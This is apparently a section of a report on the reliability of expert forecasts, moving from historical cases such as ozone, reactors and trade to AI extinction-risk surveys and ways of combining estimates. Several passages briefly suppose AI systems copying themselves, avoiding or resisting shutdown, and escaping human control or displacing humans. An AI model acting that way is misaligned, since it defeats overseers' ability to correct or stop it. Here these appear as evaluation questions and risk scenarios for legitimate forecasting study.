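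### Averages, ranges and direction

The table gives some support to the idea that experts predict average effects better than they predict who will be hurt. Trade is the clearest case. Ozone is similar, because the 1984 panel came close to the average loss but missed the Antarctic hole. Even apart from the hole, the average could hide large changes at different altitudes. Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated one scenario in which total ozone fell by only 2%, the Los Angeles Times reported, because a 10% gain lower down, where there is more ozone, offset most of a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere.

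The productivity forecasters got an average badly wrong, and economists still argue about the average effect of trade. In Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, the economist Brad DeLong says that trade did not lower the wages of less-skilled Americans at all before the mid-1990s. Experts also predicted the losers better when they were asked to. The U.S. International Trade Commission named footwear and clothing as likely losers from China's entry to the WTO, and Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up fairly well. Economists in the 1990s mostly had not asked how trade would affect particular towns.

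There is better evidence for a related rule, that the effects of a new technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that predictions of effects were significantly less accurate.

The evidence that experts' stated ranges are too narrow is much stronger, because it comes from systematic studies as well as famous cases. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that his reactor study had greatly understated its uncertainty. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* found that energy specialists' ranges for 2019 missed more often than those of simple trend models, and that their ranges for 2030 are generally narrower. Trend models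 have the same fault to a lesser degree. Several studies cited in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) found that error bars are too narrow when they are based on how well a model fitted past data.

The spread between experts' estimates also doesn't show how uncertain those estimates are. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, reports several research groups' calculations of the long-run ozone loss from constant CFC emissions, which ranged from about 5% to 9%. All the groups used the same prescribed reaction rates, so an error in those rates would have shifted every result together. In another scenario, with more chlorine and rising methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide, the results ranged from a 5.2% loss to a 0.2% gain.

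Forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected far too many reactors and far too little progress in solar power. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they overestimated climate technology. A general habit of optimism or caution cannot explain both results. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

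Forecasters expected too much of reactors, which are large projects built one at a time, and too little of solar panels, which factories make in quantity, and of recent AI, which runs on computers. Other cases don't follow this pattern. Simon expected too much of computers when he forecast that machines would soon do any human work, and the hydrogen forecasts were also too optimistic, even though the machines that make hydrogen come from factories. Gene splicing doesn't fit any simple rule. Biologists overestimated its dangers and how soon it would yield useful products, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how much it would eventually change.

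### Why the forecasts went wrong

The most damaging errors came from models that left out the mechanism that mattered. The ozone models left out reactions on polar clouds, the 1990s trade models left out lasting local damage, and Rasmussen's team included no wave high enough to flood the generators. Varying a model's numbers cannot expose this kind of fault, because the missing part has no number to vary. Johnston and Kaufman's group knew that chemists had overlooked reactions before, and hoped that "omission of critical steps is now less likely". They wrote this around the time the British team reported the ozone hole.

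Marvel and May, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, think most forecasting failures are of this type, where events fall outside the forecasters' starting assumptions. They cite shale gas, which raised known American gas reserves by 35% and forced analysts to lower their estimates of future emissions. Often, though, someone had already mentioned what the forecasts missed. Molina and Rowland had pointed out the gap in the chemistry, and Cooper had stated his assumption that other employers could absorb laid-off factory workers. Later forecasters had mostly stopped treating these points as open questions.

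Extrapolating the recent past has a more mixed record. Electricity planners did it because forecasts based on past growth had, according to Goodman and Krymm, agreed with experience for about 25 years after the war. Marvel and May report that the US Department of Energy later expected 1,200 GW of American nuclear capacity in 2000, when the country actually had 98 GW. But extrapolation would have worked well for solar forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

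Koomey, who reviewed the old energy forecasts, argues in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today* that prediction works when a system keeps the same structure and nothing surprising happens, which is possible for physical systems but very rare for economic ones. This explains why electricity demand stopped following its old path once prices rose. Solar costs fit the argument less well, since they depend on markets and subsidies and still fell steadily for decades. The specialists who doubted that trend may have had social reasons too. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, says in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?* that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

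Some experts had a stake in the answer. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. He thinks risk assessment became more useful after Three Mile Island, when analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were safe. Rowland complained that CFC makers seized on the low ozone estimates. But we can't tell which way to correct experts just from knowing that they have a stake. The nuclear industry's forecast for 2020 was within 1% of the actual figure. Many biologists who wanted fewer rules on gene splicing had an obvious interest in saying that it was safe, and Berg and Singer, who had both helped raise the alarm, concluded that those biologists were right.

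When data arrive years late, a consensus can form without them. By 2000 most economists agreed that technology, not trade, explained the pay gap. Adrian Wood, who had made the highest estimate of trade's effect, recalls in VoxEU's *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect* that they reached this view mainly because they doubted the trade explanation, and had little direct evidence about technology. In July 1998 Kay wrote that American productivity growth had not gone up, but later figures showed that it had been rising for about three years. The ozone models implied a loss of only about half a percent by 1986, which was too small to separate from natural variation, so nobody could have tested them against the global average.

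### When experts were right

The 1966 automation commission was right that weak demand, not machines, had caused most unemployment. Atmospheric chemists were right throughout that chlorine destroys ozone. The IAEA's 1996 forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was only 5% to 7% too high, and *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found Rasmussen's probabilities consistent with an accident after about 400 reactor-years. Epoch AI's group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the best score was 40.7%, but its forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

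Most of these successes involved a short horizon, a well-understood physical process, or plants already under construction. The commission's prediction is the exception, and the 1964 tax cut had given the commission an unusually good test of its reasoning.

### Remembered failures and the difference of AI

A table of cases in which experts changed their minds cannot show how often experts are wrong. Several rows would look different with another starting date. Forecasters in 1974 expected too much nuclear power, but in 2000 the EIA forecast far too little. Collections compiled for a purpose have other biases. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of histories covering 1896 to 2000, officials often ignored warnings that proved right. Someone who read only that volume would conclude that warnings deserve belief, but reading only about Asilomar would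 suggest the opposite. The EU Institute for Security Studies argues in *What we got wrong* that the vast majority of predictions are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong, so they make poor anecdotes.

Systematic collections reduce this problem but don't remove it. Fewer than half the predictions Wise checked had come true or were on the way to doing so. However, Kott and Perconti note that most studies of technology forecasts cover only forecasts made three to five years ahead, so even careful researchers know most about the range that is easiest to predict.

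Another objection is that none of these technologies resembles AI. Reactors do not design better reactors, and people could see the damage from imports or CFCs and respond to it, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one able to respond. This is a serious reason not to assume that predictions about AI err in the same direction as those in any one case. It is a weaker reason to set the record aside, because much of the record concerns the people making predictions. Physicists measuring the speed of light and engineers studying pumps were both too sure of their figures, though their subjects have little in common. Because AI has no precedent, AI researchers also lack the experience that would normally justify relying on them.

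Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents show signs of being poor forecasters, but argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate and that researchers who know the technology are among the best placed to guess. The 2022 tournament supports the first point, since the group median was clearly more accurate than the typical individual. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't help if everyone has overlooked the same mechanism. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Wise found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, while the tournament's AI specialists did better than its superforecasters on AI questions.

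### Which AI survey answers have a precedent

Forecasts of when AI will do particular tasks have the best precedent. Researchers have scored hundreds of older technology forecasts, as well as the milestone forecasts from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. For machines that can do everything, the only scored forecasts are early ones such as Simon's, which predicted dates that were far too early. Questions about AI's effects on growth, jobs and inequality have precedents in earlier questions about the effects of trade and computers.

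Estimates of reactor accident risk are a partial precedent for the survey questions about AI catastrophe. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, and it used fault trees, which aerospace engineers had already tried on complicated machines. An AI researcher who writes "5%" has no comparable data on components. Asilomar is closer in one respect, because the people who warned of the danger were developing the technology themselves, but they gave no probabilities.

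Human extinction and permanent disempowerment have no precedent. One substitute is to trust the people who do best on short-range questions, and the 2022 tournament allowed a first test of this approach. On the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

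## How much weight an AI risk survey deserves

People disagree about what a government should do with an estimate of unknown reliability, such as the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys. Some would ignore it, some think a poor estimate is better than none, and others would use the superforecasters' lower figures instead.

### The case for ignoring the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using these forecasts to justify policies that burden people, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but not to people making the forecasts or companies using them. They argue that a government owes people a reason for restricting their freedom, and that an expert estimate of 5% is not a reason unless the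 experts can explain how they arrived at it.

An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's crash risk by pointing to records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. As reference classes for extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

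A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of calculations that assume a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computing as a brain. These calculations have no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

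That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

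People often trust forecasters who cannot explain their predictions but have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets a probability ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecasters answer different questions, it takes about a trillion questions before the first is 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Their forecasts differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true chance is below 1%. On those questions, the second forecaster's error adds only about 0.00003 to the score on average, which is far less than the effect of luck on the other questions.

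The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and about 80,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, about 800 are enough. Researchers could therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events by asking about hundreds of them, though forecasting floods and bank failures well would not prove much about skill at forecasting extinction.

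Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high number can be a sign of commitment. Some forecasting sites use a scoring rule with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose a higher number. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that experts might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave these out because they think people who want restrictions must prove their case.

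### Unreliable does not mean zero

Both sides mostly agree that people can assign a probability to an event that happens only once. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle, but they object that these particular numbers are bad.

Alexander also replies to that in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he describes people who start from "we have no idea what will happen" and conclude that things will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI. A government that ignores the 5% and lets development go on as before is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. That assumption has no reference class, tested theory or track record behind it either.

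A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They also recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments should also check that their policies would do good if the risk is high.

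Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the burden of proof is reasonable as a rule for politics, because citizens can fairly demand more than a guess before the state takes something away from them. But the rule is not evidence about how large the risk is, and it doesn't help a charity or a company decide what to do with its own money.

Defenders can also say that nobody has anything better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study, uses the 2022 tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the risk of future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong. This is a good reason to look at the survey, but it does not settle how much the survey should change anyone's mind. A survey answer is evidence only if researchers would have answered differently had the danger been greater or smaller. The median for extremely bad outcomes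 stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while AI changed a great deal. Perhaps good and bad news about the danger balanced out, but 5% may also be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

People who hear the numbers also interpret them differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an AI optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Morgan wanted numbers from experts because people interpret words like "likely" very differently, but using numbers doesn't seem to remove the problem.

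### Whether superforecasters' figures should prevail

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI specialists'. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the specialists put it at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research, mostly about world events, in which trained generalists forecast better than specialists.

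On AI, however, the record favours the specialists. On the four AI questions that resolved in 2025, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. All four results depended on the same burst of progress in language models, and counted as a single surprise they favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. Specialists have also missed badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, begun in 2021, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

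Being good at forecasting test scores does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting extinction. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no link to views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100. The more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

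Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations (SD), while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 SD below the typical participant. So accuracy gives little reason to prefer either side's view of extinction. The test could easily have missed a real link between accuracy and views on extinction, though, because it had few questions, only four of them about AI test results, and the participants differed little in skill. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

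Another option is to trust whoever has forecast AI best. Kokotajlo would be a natural choice, since *AI 2027* has done well so far. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that the technical predictions held up while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. It correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and how large the biggest training run in 2024 would be. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI turns out. If so, a good record on the technology is only partly relevant to the chance of extinction, which also depends on how governments and companies respond.

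### What divides the two camps

The best evidence on why the estimates differ comes from an eight-week debate between worried and sceptical participants, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public, not the debate. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, against 31 for the worried group.

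The two groups agreed about when powerful AI would come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being.

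The worried group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about how fast things would happen. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

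So the sceptics' low figure for this century depends a lot on AI progressing slowly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. If the sceptics moved even a few percentage points of that 30% into this century, their estimate of serious harm by 2100 would rise many times over, though much of that harm could fall short of extinction. This is a better reason to doubt the 0.12% figure than the superforecasters' wrong predictions of test scores are on their own.

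The project also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. The first section explained that people can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction, but two people who disagree can expect new evidence to narrow the gap between them. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Any other result would raise it to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, but the answer could move this person's estimate a long way.

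One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theoretical arguments had. Worried participants said they would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

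McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how far each outcome would move their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. A question scores well if its answer would move the estimate a lot and is hard to guess beforehand. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

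Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts were also interested in whether researchers had succeeded in making AI do what people intend. With only eight forecasters, this is suggestive at best. Even the most informative question provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would. The disagreement will probably last well past 2030, so anyone who must decide before then has to combine the estimates.

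### Combining estimates in log-odds

The usual way to combine small probabilities is to convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 1% is −4.60 and 5% is −2.94. Suppose your own estimate is 1% and the survey's is 5%, and each has a standard deviation of 1.5. That means it would be ordinary for the odds to be about 4.5 times too high or too low. The weight for each estimate is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

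combined log-odds = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates in log-odds, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, the combined estimate is halfway between x₁ and x₂, at −3.77, or about 2.3%. If the survey's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1.5, its weight falls from a half to a fifth, and the combined estimate is about 1.4%. The table also gives the mean probability under each distribution.

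| Treatment | Weight on the survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your estimate alone | None | 1% | 2.6% |
| Survey alone | All | 5% | 10% |
| Both, with equal uncertainty | One half | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Both, with the survey's uncertainty doubled | One fifth | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The survey's mean is 10%, twice its median of 5%, because its 95% range, 0.3% to 50%, extends much further above the median than below it. If you have to act on expected losses and have only the survey to go on, 10% is the right figure, assuming the 5% is a rough approximation of some better-informed estimate. But if the respondents had already averaged over their own doubts before writing 5%, taking the mean counts the same uncertainty twice.

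Relying on the survey alone also has the strange result that a less reliable survey can be more alarming. If you double its standard deviation, the median stays at 5%, but the mean rises from 10% to about 20%. You can avoid this by including an estimate of your own, even a vague one, because a less reliable survey then moves you less from that estimate. Someone with no opinion about AI can base the estimate on how often experts' fears of disaster come true.

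Equal weights make sense if you think the survey is about as likely to be wrong as you are and its errors are independent of yours. Doubling the survey's uncertainty makes sense if you have a well-informed view and think the survey answers are noisy. The case for doubling it is that the spread among the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, from 0.25% to 12% for the middle half, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3, and averaging many answers does not remove the errors they share. If the "1 in X" format would cut AI researchers' estimates as sharply as it cut those of college graduates, even 3 is far too small.

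If you suspect the survey is biased in a known direction, none of this applies, and you should shift the estimate instead of widening it. For example, if you think worried people were more likely to respond and that this doubled the survey's odds, you would halve its odds before combining the estimates. The survey's figure then falls from 5% to 2.6%, and the combined estimate from 2.3% to 1.6%. If your own 1% comes partly from reading about the survey, you have already given it some weight and should now give it less.

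Log-odds are not always the right scale either. Averaging in log-odds suits noisy estimates of the same thing, but the worried and sceptical groups seem to have different pictures of the world, and one picture may be right. In that case, an ordinary average is better, weighted by how likely you think each side is to be right. For the groups' final figures of 20% and 0.12%, an even split gives about 10%, while averaging in log-odds gives 1.7%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the worried group is right gives about 2%, nearly all of it from that group's figure. Lewis's review group made the same complaint about Rasmussen's estimate for the control rods.

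### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions, so they offer another source of estimates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically detectable difference between several systems and superforecasters on the institute's test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their scores, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares AI systems with past human performance.

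A live contest gave similar results. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

AI forecasters are useful mainly because they are fast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says they can do a week of human research in half an hour. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. They could keep forecasts up to date for all 75 AI risk questions, or estimate how those forecasts would change under many different policies. They could also answer the roughly 800 questions about rare events needed to detect exaggerated fears, which is a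 lot to ask of people.

AI systems are weaker in the areas where risk surveys need the most help. Whether humanity would survive if HLMI were built is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Whether a law would reduce the risk is a causal question, which is harder still because nobody sees what would have happened without the law. The institute is trying to study causal questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how much difference it makes.

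AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. Alexander writes that earlier in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd thinks AI solved one in September. Because AI forecasters learn from human writing, their estimates of extinction risk are not an independent check on the experts' estimates.

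### Which decisions depend on the number

A probability matters to a decision only if a different probability would lead to a different choice. Suppose a measure would reduce the chance of extinction from AI by one hundredth, for example from 5% to 4.95%. Suppose also that we count only the 8 billion people now alive, and that society will pay $100,000 to save a life, far less than rich governments usually would.

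| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Most that the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 96,000 | about $10 billion |
| 0.5% | 400,000 | $40 billion |
| 5% | 4 million | $400 billion |
| 20% | 16 million | $1.6 trillion |

A $5 billion programme of safety research and testing would be worthwhile in every row, whether the sceptics or the worried experts are right. A measure costing $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the world's yearly output, would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 12.5%. A long halt to AI development could easily cost that much, because it would also delay the benefits of the technology. Whether the risk is 0.5% or 20% therefore matters for measures like this, and a survey median is not reliable enough to decide them.

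One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. By this arithmetic, that is right for any measure costing less than about $80 billion, but for more expensive measures the difference between 1% and 25% starts to matter.

The table also assumes that the measure removes one hundredth of the risk, which is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the $1 trillion halt cut the risk in half, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.25%. If it drove development to less careful companies or countries, it could raise the risk, and then a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger argument against the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would backfire, which a survey of how worried researchers are can't test.

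Surveys also rarely specify what precautions respondents should assume. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to show the problem. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, which lowers the chance of extinction, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. A researcher who answers 5% because they expect governments to regulate AI firmly might answer 15% if they expected no firm regulation, so the 5% is a poor guide to whether regulation is needed.

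Narayanan and Kapoor worry that small probabilities multiplied by enormous losses can justify almost anything. Counting all the people who might ever live can make even a one-in-a-billion risk outweigh every other problem. Even in the table, which leaves out future people, a 0.5% risk justifies spending $40 billion on a measure that removes a hundredth of it. This is a reason to be cautious about acting on the product of two guesses, especially when the measure is expensive and hard to reverse. The objection is much weaker for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which would also help prevent ordinary crime and accidents.

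Some burdensome measures can wait for evidence. A government could pass a law now that takes effect only if evaluators find an AI that copies itself and resists being switched off. Sceptics could support it because they think such an AI is unlikely to appear soon and would change their minds if one did. Worried experts could support it because they expect to need it. But the evidence might come too late to act on. The two sides disagree about that, as they do about the risk itself, because they expect events to move at different speeds.
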